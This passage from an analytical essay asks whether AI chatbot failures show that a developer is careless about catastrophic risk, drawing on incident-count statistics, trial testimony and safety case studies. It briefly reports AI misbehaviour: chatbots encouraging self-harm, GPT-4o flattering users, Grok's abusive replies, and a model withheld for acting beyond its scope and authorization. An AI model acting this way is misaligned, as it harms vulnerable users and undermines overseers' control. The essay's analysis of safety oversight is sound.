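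Two people can apply the rule correctly and still disagree. After a headline failure, someone who previously gave a 0.1 chance of carelessness should move to 0.15, and someone who gave 0.8 should move to 0.86. Even the overruled warning leaves them far apart, at 0.4 and 0.96.

The result also depends on how often careful developers fail. If better methods of control cut their chance of a headline failure from 0.5 to 0.1, while careless developers stayed at 0.8, the ratio for an ordinary failure would be 8 instead of 1.6. The same failure would then be much stronger evidence of carelessness than it was in the early days of chatbots.

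### Chance in small counts

Counting failures over a year might seem fairer than judging a developer by one of them, but the counts are so small that luck plays a large part. The Poisson distribution describes this kind of luck. It gives the probability of each possible number of events when they occur independently of one another at a steady average rate. If the rate is λ, the probability of exactly k events is

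λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! counts as 1).

A developer whose true rate is one visible failure a year has a 0.37 chance of a year with none, a 0.37 chance of exactly one, and a 0.26 chance of two or more. For a developer with a rate of two a year, the chance of two or more is 0.59. A year with two or more failures is therefore only about 2.2 times as likely for the worse developer as for the better one. If the careless developers were the ones with the rate of two, such a year would raise the observer's probability that the developer is careless from 0.4 to 0.6.

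Ranking developers by their failures is even less reliable. Over the same year, the one of the two developers with half the failure rate will have at least as many failures as the other about 39% of the time. Injury rates at industrial firms have the same weakness. A longer record would help, but AI developers change their models, managers and procedures so quickly that a failure from three years ago may be poor evidence about the company today.

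### What distorts the count

Besides luck, observers face the problem that some failures are more likely than others to become public. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of incidents reflects how readily people notice and report harm, how much people use the systems, and how often use leads to harm. Only the last depends much on the developer's care.

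The number of users differs enormously between products. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, an article from October 2026, gives an outside estimate of 1.1 billion monthly users for ChatGPT in May and a company figure of 117 million for Grok in March. If the two chatbots misbehaved equally often per user, ChatGPT would produce about nine times as many bad conversations. (The comparison is rough, because it is unclear how the Grok figure counts people who use it inside X.)

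The number of failures can rise even as the failure rate falls. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots in the United States encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when users sought support. By their estimate, the number of such conversations rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But the total number of conversations on the subject tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from 60% to about a third. Someone who saw only the number of bad conversations would have concluded that chatbots were getting more dangerous to talk to. The estimate extrapolates from OpenAI's figures to all chatbots, and the researchers' model gave only a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per use had fallen.

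Dividing by the number of users suits failures like Bing's threats, which depended on how many people got into long arguments with it, but not a faulty update that reaches everyone at once. GPT-4o's flattery would still have been one failure with a tenth of ChatGPT's users, although it might have taken longer to attract attention.

Failures are also easier to see when a product's answers are public, so if two developers are equally careless, the one with the more public product will look worse. Grok replies to people in public on X, where anyone can see and share a bad answer, while a ChatGPT conversation stays private unless the user posts it.

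According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), the AI Incident Database relies on media reports, which are more likely to cover surprising or controversial events, and people submit only a very small fraction of those reports, nearly all in English. Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into such a database as a funnel. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, keep a record and report it; then the database has to pick up the report and judge it relevant. Small differences at each step compound. To use invented numbers, a type of failure with an 80% chance of passing each of the six steps would reach the database 26% of the time, and one with a 50% chance would reach it less than 2% of the time. Their example of an incident that gets through easily is a shocking answer from an American chatbot that goes viral. A credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain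 postcodes in a country where few people speak English usually does not get through.

Press attention also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, notes that reports increase when public interest in AI rises, and that individual incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. Underreporting is probably the bigger effect, according to the paper. If so, a developer that failed in 2023, when chatbots were a novelty, may have received more attention than one that did the same thing later.

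#### Disclosure

Companies seldom report their own failures. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the US securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. When a company does publish information, its record can look worse as a result. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that encouraged self-harm and counted two cases of harm in 2024 and between about 10,000 and 110,000 in 2025. Two entries accounted for nearly all of the increase, and one was based on OpenAI's own statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts.

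Hospitals have the same problem, and researchers have studied it there with much better data. *Evaluation of surveillance bias* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) found that American hospitals with higher quality scores did more to prevent blood clots in patients' veins but recorded worse clot rates. Hospitals that used more scans found more clots. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) found practically no correlation (−0.01) between how often staff at English hospitals reported safety incidents and the hospitals' death rates. Staff reported somewhat more incidents where they felt the hospital encouraged reporting, and somewhat fewer where they felt it punished the people involved. The researchers advised against using reporting rates to judge a hospital's safety.

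The comparison with AI developers is imperfect, since users can expose a chatbot's bad answers without the company's help. But outsiders often depend on the company or on leaks for the details that produced the ratio of 6. Suppose that a careful developer that has overruled a warning admits it 80% of the time, that a careless one admits it 20% of the time, and that nothing leaks. The chance that an observer hears such an admission is then 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for a careless developer and 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 for a careful one. The ratio falls from 6 to 1.5, slightly less than the ratio for the bare headline.

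Comparing OpenAI with Microsoft is difficult because OpenAI disclosed its testers' unease itself, whereas the warning to Microsoft came out through unnamed sources. An observer who ignores this difference will penalise OpenAI for its candour. OpenAI still made a mistake, though, and how far the observer should correct for its candour depends on how often other developers overrule warnings without disclosing it, which outsiders don't know.

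#### Failures with a shared cause

An observer who sees three failures should count them separately only if they are independent, meaning that one does not make the others more likely once the developer's carelessness is taken into account. In that case, the observer can apply the ratio of 1.6 three times, which gives 4.1 and moves the chance of carelessness from 0.4 to 0.73. In July 2025, Grok's abuse of Polish politicians, its praise of Hitler and its violent fantasies could each have been a news story, but they all followed the same change to its code. If one mistake fully explains all three, the observer should count it once and stay at 0.52.

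Databases do not always make this correction. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that one product can generate many incidents and that databases may record related events separately. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an incident monitor that groups news articles within a four-day window, so it can count a follow-up story a week later as a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for the self-harm cases and found 77 matching entries for 2025, but three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

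### A year without failures

With the numbers in the table, a year without a headline failure lowers the observer's probability from 0.4 to 0.21, a bigger change than a failure produces. If even careful developers fail half the time, avoiding failure is difficult, which is why the change is larger.

A year without a visible failure is evidence of care only if people would have noticed a failure. Suppose a developer has so few users that its chance of a headline failure in a year is 0.08 if it is careless and 0.05 if it is careful. A failure is still 1.6 times as likely if the developer is careless, but after a clean year the observer should lower the probability that it is careless only from 0.4 to 0.39. Luck can also produce a clean year. If failures follow a Poisson distribution, a developer that averages one a year has a 37% chance of having none in a given year, and one that averages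 three has a 5% chance.

A developer that publishes no account of its mistakes could have made very few, or its staff could be keeping quiet about them. *Psychological safety and patient safety*, a review of research on whether hospital staff feel able to speak up, notes that a low number of reports can look like good teamwork when it reflects underreporting or fear.

The absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence than any of this. If a careless developer had a 1% chance of causing one in a given year and a careful developer had a 0.1% chance, a year without a catastrophe would lower the observer's probability that the developer is careless from 0.4 to 0.398. Observers cannot wait for catastrophes to find out which developers are careful, so it is natural to look at more frequent events, such as product failures.

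### From product care to catastrophic-risk care

The model so far treats carelessness as a single trait that a developer either has or lacks. This favours the carry-over view from the start, because any evidence of carelessness with products automatically counts as evidence of carelessness with catastrophic risk. A fairer model gives each developer two traits, care over products and care over catastrophic risk, and allows any relationship between them.

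The model needs three quantities:

- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between the two traits across developers. At 1, the developers that are most careful with products are also the most careful about catastrophic risk, in exact proportion. At 0, knowing one trait is no help in predicting the other.
- r is the reliability of the visible record, meaning the share of the differences between developers' records that comes from real differences in product care. The rest comes from luck, user numbers, press attention and the other distortions.
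- z is how far a developer's record lies from the average, in standard deviations. A standard deviation is a measure of the typical spread, and on a bell curve about two-thirds of cases lie within one of them on either side of the average.

The best prediction of how far the developer's catastrophic-risk care lies from the average, also in standard deviations, is then

ρ × √r × z

The square root appears because a noisy measure has a correlation of √r with the thing it measures. A developer whose record is 1.5 standard deviations worse than average is among roughly the worst 7%. If r = 0.3, the observer should expect that developer's product care to be about 0.8 standard deviations below average (√0.3 × 1.5), because some of its bad record is probably bad luck. If ρ = 0.5, the observer should expect its catastrophic-risk care to be half as far below average, about 0.4 standard deviations.

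A shift of 0.4 is modest. If the traits follow a bell curve, there is still about a one in three chance that this developer, with one of the worst public records in the industry, is more careful than average about catastrophic risk. The table gives the predicted shortfall for the same bad record under other assumptions.

| Correlation between the traits (ρ) | Noisy record (r = 0.3) | Reliable record (r = 0.8) |
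|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 1.07 |

The formula assumes that the noise in a developer's record is unrelated to how carefully the developer handles catastrophic risk. If developers that take catastrophic risk seriously also publish more about their mistakes, their records will look worse than they deserve. A failure should then shift an observer's view less than the formula predicts, and could even shift it the other way.

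People who hold the carry-over view think ρ is high, and people who hold the divergence view think it is close to zero. They could agree on every fact about Bing, Gemini, GPT-4o and Grok and still disagree about ρ. Better reporting of product failures would raise r, but even with a perfect record the prediction is ρ × z. At ρ = 0.1, an observer would learn almost nothing about how a developer handles catastrophic risk from even the worst scandals in the industry.

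To estimate ρ, researchers would have to measure both traits separately across many developers, but there are few leading developers. With eight, an observed correlation of 0.5 would be statistically compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9. Measurement errors would also tend to pull the observed correlation towards zero, which would make the divergence view seem better supported than it is.

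## Why might carelessness with products extend to catastrophic risk?

There are too few leading developers to measure ρ, the correlation between care over products and care over catastrophic risk. People who hold the carry-over view therefore argue mostly from mechanisms, which are ways the weakness behind a bad chatbot could also affect how a company handles a dangerous model. To support their view, a mechanism must link the two kinds of care within a company and be stronger at some companies than at others.

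### The same executives

The chief executive of an AI company can decide when to release a chatbot update and when to release a model that might help someone build a weapon. If that person is impatient with safety checks, they will make both decisions worse, and subordinates who want promotion will learn to be impatient too.

Some evidence on this comes from the spring 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, a co-founder, accused Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning its charitable mission. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that lawyers had cleared a model to skip the internal safety board. The local news site Piedmont Exedra reported that Tasha McCauley, a former director,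 said the board had been hearing that others at the company were "copying" Altman's dishonesty.

Altman testified that he had not tried to deceive the board. KTVU's *Live updates* from the courtroom also include testimony from Jeremy Kolter, an AI safety researcher who joined the board in August 2024. Kolter said that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety and that in his experience the company had not put profit first. The verdict doesn't help decide between these accounts because the jury found that Musk had sued too late.

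If executives are the main link between the two kinds of carelessness, a product failure should be more informative when an executive's decision caused it. Musk's reported objections to restrictions on Grok's image generator would then be stronger evidence of how xAI handles catastrophic risk than the engineer's mistake that revived Grok's old instructions. A change of chief executive should also affect a developer's care with products and with catastrophic risk at about the same time.

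But the head of a large company delegates, approving very few prompt edits, and may still take a close interest in a potentially catastrophic model because so much depends on it. In that case, a sloppy chatbot would show only that the chief executive was not paying attention to the chatbot.

### The same race

Product tests and dangerous-capability evaluations often compete for the same few weeks before a launch, so a company that brings the launch forward to beat a rival may cut both. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modelled this incentive mathematically in *Racing to the precipice*. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The first to finish wins, whatever precautions it has taken. The danger can grow with more teams and more hostility between them, especially if taking risks improves a team's chances more than skill does.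 It also grows when teams know more about each other's progress.

The model includes only one kind of safety, so it cannot show that a hurried company neglects chatbot safety and catastrophic risk together. But if a shared deadline links the two, testing for both should get shorter when a rival is about to launch and longer again when the pressure eases.

Companies do sometimes hold back a model despite competition. In September 2026, OpenAI called off the release of a new Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*, 2026). This means the model could not be relied on to do only what it had permission to do. The decision does not show that the testing behind it was adequate. On the same day, Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing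 enough about security* (2026) described emails in which staff worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing.

A bigger difficulty for the carry-over view is that all the leading developers are in the same race, which could make every one of them less careful without making any one developer's scandals informative. The race would raise ρ only if some companies felt the pressure more than others. This is plausible, since Microsoft saw a rare chance in early 2023 to take search users from Google, and a company that is behind may feel it has less to lose. But an observer would need evidence that the pressure on a particular developer was unusual.

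### Shortcuts that become normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) described how an organisation can drift into danger without anyone deciding to take a large risk. She studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets when rubber seals called O-rings failed to contain it.

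Engineers had known for years that the seals in the space shuttle's boosters were not working as designed. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they found that hot gas had eroded one of them. They analysed the damage, concluded that the joint still had enough of a safety margin, and kept flying. When later flights came back with similar or somewhat worse damage, they cited the earlier safe returns as one reason to accept it. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued that the weather was too cold for the seals. By then NASA was used to flying with damaged seals, and the engineers had to prove that it was unsafe to launch.

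Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the managers mostly followed NASA's own procedures, and each decision looked reasonable in light of the one before. They did not knowingly gamble with the astronauts' lives. People inside such an organisation would therefore sincerely deny that they were cutting corners.

An AI developer could drift in the same way. A team releases a model without a full review because a deadline is close, and nothing bad happens. The next exception is easier to justify, and after a few years skipping the full review is normal. If this is right, the most dangerous shortcuts are the ones that never caused a scandal. A public failure can stop the drift by forcing the company to examine the shortcuts it has tolerated. After the ChatGPT flattery episode, OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch. But xAI launched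 Grok 4 on schedule the day after it had to switch off Grok's replies, and staff could conclude from such a launch that a scandal need not delay a release.

The comparison with Challenger has two weaknesses, however. Damage to the O-rings was a warning about the same part that later failed, whereas a company that gets used to a chatbot's odd tone may become lenient only about tone. That leniency would spread to its tests for help with biological weapons only if the same people grant exceptions in both areas, or if staff in one area learn what is normal from staff in the other. Vaughan also reconstructed a single disaster, already knowing how it ended. Many organisations must have tolerated similar deviations without a disaster, and those cases are rarely studied.

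### What employees learn about speaking up

In February 2018, when Musk was leaving OpenAI, he told a meeting of its staff that he meant to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human abilities across the board, on his own. Josh Achiam, an employee, objected that racing towards it looked unsafe. According to Achiam's testimony at the trial, as KTVU reported it, Musk snapped and called him a jackass. Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, later presented Achiam with a golden trophy in the shape of a jackass that read "Never stop being a jackass for safety". (Achiam still works at OpenAI and has a stake in it worth more than $50 million, so he was not a neutral witness.)

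Employees learn from how managers handle concerns about products whether speaking up will achieve anything and how it will hurt them. They can easily apply that lesson to other subjects. Someone who has watched managers brush aside a colleague's doubts about a chatbot's personality may keep quiet about a strange result in a test of weapons knowledge. Outsiders would probably see few signs of this at first, then resignations, leaks and lawsuits as employees give up on raising concerns internally.

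Some of those signs are visible. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* describes a lawsuit in which a former xAI engineer claims the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about Grok, including its safety and discriminatory bias. At OpenAI, the emails about monitoring became public in September 2026, and a dispute over fired safety researchers followed in October. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings exposed the danger of leaving companies to supervise themselves. Twenty House Democrats then asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026).

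A lawsuit gives one side's story, Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so already has a position on the subject, and a company may have an unrelated reason for dismissing someone who raised concerns. Still, other employees do not know the true reason. If they believe a colleague was dismissed for speaking up, they may stay silent even if that belief is wrong.

The mechanism is probably weaker for catastrophic risk than for ordinary product problems. Many people who test for catastrophic dangers took the job because they worry about them, and can find similar work elsewhere, so they may speak up when a product tester would not. Companies can also repair the damage by admitting mistakes. OpenAI publicly admitted that it was wrong to launch the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' unease, and a tester who read that would have more reason to speak up next time.

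### Not knowing which model is dangerous

A company that intends to be much stricter with dangerous models still has to recognise them first. Developers cannot fully predict what a new model will be able to do, so they test it to find out. A model that everyone expects to be a routine upgrade will go through the routine process, run by people with their usual habits. If the model turns out to be dangerous, whether they catch it will depend on those habits.

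Rosie Campbell made a version of this argument at the Musk trial. Campbell worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, most recently on its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of very advanced AI and how to reduce them. Piedmont Exedra reported that Campbell had seen the company turn from research towards products, and left after OpenAI dissolved that team and another that worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. At the trial, Campbell discussed Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Campbell accepted that the model itself did not pose a great risk, but argued that the precedent mattered because a company needs to establish safety processes, and know that people follow them reliably, before its models become dangerous.

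The argument is stronger than it may first appear, because a review is partly how a company finds out that a model is low-risk. Someone who skips the review because they think the model is harmless has assumed what the review is meant to find out. They may well be right, as Microsoft apparently was in India, but they hadn't established it in the way the process requires.

Reliability also takes a long time to demonstrate. If a developer completes the required review for 20 releases in a row, that record is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a process that people skip up to 14% of the time. After 100 releases without a lapse, the figure falls to 3%. A company couldn't safely build up such a record on dangerous models alone, so it has to practise on harmless ones.

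This calculation assumes that staff are as likely to skip the review of a dangerous model as of a harmless one, which a defender of the divergence view would deny. People do tend to concentrate when the stakes are obvious. Putting every small update through the heaviest review would also be wasteful, and staff might come to treat the review as a formality. Safety frameworks use thresholds for this reason. A narrower version of Campbell's point still holds. A company can reasonably have a lighter process for models it expects to be safe, but if people skip even that process when it is inconvenient, there is little reason to expect them to follow the heavier one under more pressure.

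David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made a similar argument at the trial. Musk's lawyers asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that it didn't need one. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and because the question was hypothetical, his answer is an opinion about what boards should tolerate, not evidence of what happened.

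Campbell was also Musk's witness but did not help him much. SarkariForms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a repost of a Business Insider article, reports that Campbell said xAI probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. Campbell had also signed the 2023 letter calling for Altman's return, fearing that OpenAI's staff would otherwise go to Microsoft, which seemed even less likely to be devoted to AI safety.

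### The brown M&Ms

Van Halen's contract with concert promoters in the early 1980s required a bowl of M&Ms backstage with all the brown ones removed. In his memoir, *Crazy from the Heat* (1997), the band's singer, David Lee Roth, explained the clause as a visible test for hidden safety problems. The band travelled with nine trucks of equipment when many venues were used to three, and the contract had many technical requirements for weight, power and access. If a promoter missed them, the stage could sink through the floor or something could fall on the crew. When Roth found a brown M&M, he had the whole production checked, and he said the check always turned up a technical error.

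Roth was telling a good story about himself many years later, and nobody recorded how often the test worked. Still, the logic is sound. Removing brown M&Ms takes patience but no skill, so a promoter who had read the contract carefully would almost never fail. More importantly, the same crew had to read the whole contract, so whoever missed the line about sweets had probably not read the lines about the stage carefully either.

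An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that last condition. Suppose half of all crews are careless. A careless crew leaves brown M&Ms in the bowl 50% of the time, and a careful one 2% of the time. If the crew that fills the bowl also builds the stage, brown M&Ms are 25 times as likely when the stage crew is careless as when it is careful. Now suppose half the venues hand the catering to a separate firm, whose care has nothing to do with the stage crew's. At those venues, brown M&Ms appear 26% of the time either way. Across all venues, they appear 38% of the time when the stage crew is careless and 14% of the time when it is careful. The likelihood ratio drops from 25 to about 2.7, so finding a brown M&M raises the band's estimate that the stage crew is careless from 50% to only 73%, instead of 96%.

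A chatbot's bad behaviour is a poorer test of carelessness than a brown M&M. Controlling a chatbot is hard, so careful developers fail too. The people who tune its personality may never see the company's tests for weapons knowledge, much as a separate caterer might have nothing to do with the stage. AI companies also know that the public is watching their chatbots, and can polish them for that reason alone, whereas Van Halen's promoters did not know what the M&Ms were for. Finally, Roth did not have to rely on the M&Ms, because he could inspect the stage, and most outsiders cannot make an equivalent inspection at an AI company.

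### Does misconduct carry over in other fields?

Researchers have tested whether people and companies that behave badly in one area also behave badly in another, usually with far more cases than are available in AI.

*Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings* (Griffin, Kruger and Maturana, 2019) used hacked data from Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs. The study covered 11,235 people: police officers, financial advisers, defendants in cases brought by the US securities regulator, and senior executives. Officers and advisers with a record of misconduct were significantly more likely to have used the site than similar colleagues with clean records. Companies whose chief executive or chief financial officer had used it were more than twice as likely to engage in misconduct.

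A small risk can still be small after it doubles. If 3% of companies ordinarily committed misconduct and 6% did so under an unfaithful executive, 94% of the companies with such an executive would have committed none. The result could also partly reflect who gets caught, because people who leave traces on a website for affairs may be worse at hiding things generally, including misconduct at work.

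*Financial misconduct and employee mistreatment* (Raghunandan, 2021) compared American firms' financial conduct with their record of wage theft, meaning failure to pay workers what the law entitles them to. Wage theft was more common at firms that had just met or narrowly beaten their earnings targets, which suggests that pressure to meet those targets caused some of it. It also tended to come before financial misconduct. This is roughly what the carry-over view would predict, but firms also became more likely to turn to financial misconduct after the authorities caught them stealing wages. If AI developers behaved like this, one that had been punished for an embarrassing chatbot might fix its products and spend less time on work the public can't see.

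A study of surgeons comes closer to ordinary carelessness. *Use of Unsolicited Patient Observations to Identify Surgeons With Increased Risk for Postoperative Complications* (Cooper, Guillamondegui and colleagues, 2017) covered 32,125 patients of 817 surgeons at seven American academic medical centres. It counted the complaints that earlier patients made about each surgeon in the two years before an operation. After adjustment for other differences, patients of the quarter of surgeons with the most complaints had a complication rate 13.9% higher than patients of the quarter with the fewest. Since about 11% of all patients had a complication, the gap is roughly one and a half percentage points.

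The researchers suggested that surgeons who are rude to patients may also be rude to nurses and other colleagues, who then hesitate to point out problems during an operation. That would be the same speaking-up mechanism. But the study shows only an association, and its adjustments may not fully account for some surgeons taking on harder cases.

Some of the same researchers later used a more direct measure, complaints by co-workers, in *Association of Coworker Reports About Unprofessional Behavior by Surgeons With Surgical Complications in Their Patients* (2019). Among 13,653 patients of 202 surgeons, complications were 14.3% more common if the surgeon had one to three reports than if the surgeon had none, and 11.9% more common if the surgeon had four or more. The finding supports the first study, although oddly, complications were not more common with four or more reports than with one to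 three.

Together, these studies make it unlikely that conduct in one area is generally unrelated to conduct in another, but the associations are modest and justify only a small change of mind about any one person or company. The studies also match the AI case imperfectly. Those on infidelity and wage theft concern deliberate rule-breaking, and those on surgeons concern individuals who perform the operations themselves. None covers a large engineering organisation that failed to foresee how its product would behave.

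Davidson, Dey and Smith (2015) found in *Executives' "Off-the-Job" Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk* that chief executives and chief financial officers with a record of legal infractions were more likely to commit fraud themselves. Executives who owned luxury goods such as expensive cars were not. But when the chief executive owned such goods, other insiders were more likely to commit fraud, and the company's accounts were more likely to contain unintentional errors. The researchers attributed this to looser controls. Lax leadership may therefore lead to honest mistakes as well as dishonesty. That would have to be true for carelessness with products to extend to catastrophic risk, though the mistakes in this study were all in financial reporting.

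## Why might product quality and catastrophic-risk care differ?

A defender of the divergence view can accept that lax executives cause honest mistakes, and still deny that a rude chatbot reveals much about how its maker would handle a model that could kill people. Benjamin Hilton made an early case for this in March 2023, in the 80,000 Hours article on Bing. (Hilton disclosed that a brother had worked for OpenAI.)

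Hilton was most concerned about AI systems that pursue goals, because almost any goal gives a system a reason to protect itself and gain power. Bing probably had no goals in that sense, and its release was more like that of the notoriously buggy video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. A publisher can release a buggy game and fix it later, angering some customers, but a developer can't undo the harm after its model has helped someone start a pandemic. Hilton's best guess was that companies have stronger incentives to be careful as their systems become more dangerous, in which case Bing shows only how Microsoft behaves when little is at stake.

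### How far the incentive goes

Hilton offered no evidence for this guess, and the incentive is limited because a company's owners cannot lose more than the company is worth. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company is worth $500 billion and one of its models could cause $5 trillion of damage. A precaution that lowers the chance of this by one in a thousand is worth $5 billion to the world but at most $500 million to the owners. That is probably still more than they would pay to avoid a week of mocking headlines, so Hilton is right that danger strengthens the incentive. But once a disaster is big enough to ruin the company, the owners have no more financial reason to prevent one ten times bigger. Executives who care about other people's lives, or their own, may go further.

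Even if Hilton is right about incentives, the argument supports the divergence view less than it seems to, because it concerns how careful companies are in absolute terms, while ρ depends on how they compare with each other. If every developer were three times as careful with dangerous models as with chatbots, all of them would be safer than their chatbots suggest, but their ranking would stay the same and ρ would be 1. For ρ to be low, some companies must increase their care much more than others when models are dangerous, or all of them must reach nearly the same high standard.

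Hilton also conceded that companies in a race may release AI systems too early, probably "whether they're dangerous or not". This is in tension with the claim about incentives, because the most dangerous models are usually also the most capable, and so the most valuable to release first. It isn't obvious whether the danger or the reward for haste has more influence on a company.

Hilton also conceded that a company might build a dangerous system without realising it, and thought this unlikely for systems that could cause a large catastrophe, but worth taking seriously. The same problem motivates Rosie Campbell's argument for reliable reviews.

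Developers address this by testing every leading model on a schedule and leaving a margin for error. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without added safeguards, and warning thresholds set well below them. If a model stays under a threshold, Google considers it unlikely that its models will reach the critical level before the next regular test. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 74 of 76 easy hacking challenges, 11 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones, and Google judged that it had not reached the critical level for autonomous cyberattacks.

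With a system like this, nobody has to suspect that a model is dangerous before testing it. But it works only if staff run the tests on time, the tests measure the right abilities, and no model improves so fast that it passes straight through the safety margin. The margin protects much better against an unexpectedly capable model than against a missed test.

### Separate teams

A developer may have one team write the rules on what a chatbot can say, another tune its manner and a third test whether it could help with a weapon, and these teams may have different habits. Google is a good test of how much this separation matters because, for a time, one part of the company ran the Gemini app while another built the models behind it.

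When Gemini's image generator failed in February 2024, the Gemini app team was not part of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. It joined that October, as Pichai (2024) told staff in *The AI opportunity*. Raghavan, who apologised for the images, was not at DeepMind either. Someone who thinks product quality and catastrophic-risk care diverge could therefore argue that the failure reflected on the people who ran the app and had little to do with those who tested Gemini for biological hazards.

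The testing was less divided than the teams, though. Google's first technical report on the model, *Gemini* (2023), came out two months before the failure. It describes a group outside the model's development team that ran tests at key milestones to inform release decisions. The tests covered both Google's content policies and dangerous capabilities, including biohazards, persuasion and cyberattacks. According to *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024), a paper on Google DeepMind's methods, the company's Responsibility and Safety Council met before the first Gemini release to learn how to interpret the results.

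The council is a shared pathway, meaning a control, team or decision process that both a visible failure and a catastrophe would have to pass through. If the testing group and the council examined the image feature and approved it, the failure reflects on people who also deal with catastrophic risk. If the app team launched the feature without them, the failure reflects much less on them, though it raises the question of why a product team could bypass them.

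Google reorganised the work after the failure. In April 2024, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that some responsible-AI teams would move from Google's research division to DeepMind, to be closer to where the company built its models. Others had recently joined a central Trust and Safety team. Google was also standardising its launch requirements for AI features. The app team moved to DeepMind in October, which Pichai expected to improve feedback between the teams and get new models into the app faster.

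*Gemini 2.5* describes two separate sets of tests that Google had by 2025. One covered content policies, child safety and unfair bias, and the other covered weapons, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and deceptive behaviour by the model. People outside the model's development team ran the release tests and gave the team only general findings. They kept the individual prompts secret so that the developers could not train the model to pass. The results on content went to the Responsibility and Safety Council for its review of the release.

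In August, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving an AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into the organisation that handles its lobbying and public policy. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal, added that the team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and also studies chatbots' psychological effects on users. So one team at Google works on both catastrophic risks and the kind of harm that GPT-4o's flattery might have done, which counts against a clean separation between product quality and catastrophic-risk care.

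The same move also gives a reason for the divergence view. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building. If they are right, Google's work on catastrophic risk could get worse without any change Gemini users would notice.

Frequent reorganisation also makes old failures harder to interpret, because the organisation that produced them has changed. Since its AI generated images of Black Nazi soldiers, Google has reorganised several times and changed the leader of its AI laboratory once. The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* reports that Demis Hassabis handed the daily running of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu in August.

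Having separate teams can lower ρ without bringing it to zero, because the teams still share executives, budgets and deadlines. Suppose these company-wide influences account for a quarter of the variance in care between developers, for both products and catastrophic risk, and that the rest depends on the team and is unrelated between teams. Then ρ is 0.25. A developer whose public record is 1.5 standard deviations worse than average, measured as noisily as before (r = 0.3), should be only about 0.2 standard deviations below average in its catastrophic-risk care. If the company-wide share were three-quarters, it should be about 0.6 below.

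### Competition for effort

In the divergence view as described so far, the two kinds of care are more or less unrelated. But they could also compete, in which case an excellent chatbot might even be a sign that its developer handles catastrophic risk badly.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies how to reward someone who has several tasks when some are easier to measure than others. One example is paying teachers based on pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes expect teachers to spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete for the same attention. Under some conditions, a fixed wage is best even if one task is easy to measure.

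They thought this could explain a pattern in fast food. Franchisees, who run restaurants as their own businesses, kept at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus for sales or profits. A manager with a large sales bonus might neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure and belongs to the company.

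AI developers face a similar imbalance. Users, customers and journalists react to a chatbot within days, but hardly anyone outside the company can tell whether the company has done its catastrophic-risk work well. A simplified version of the economists' model shows what may follow. It leaves out risk and measurement error, and treats the developer as the one who responds to rewards.

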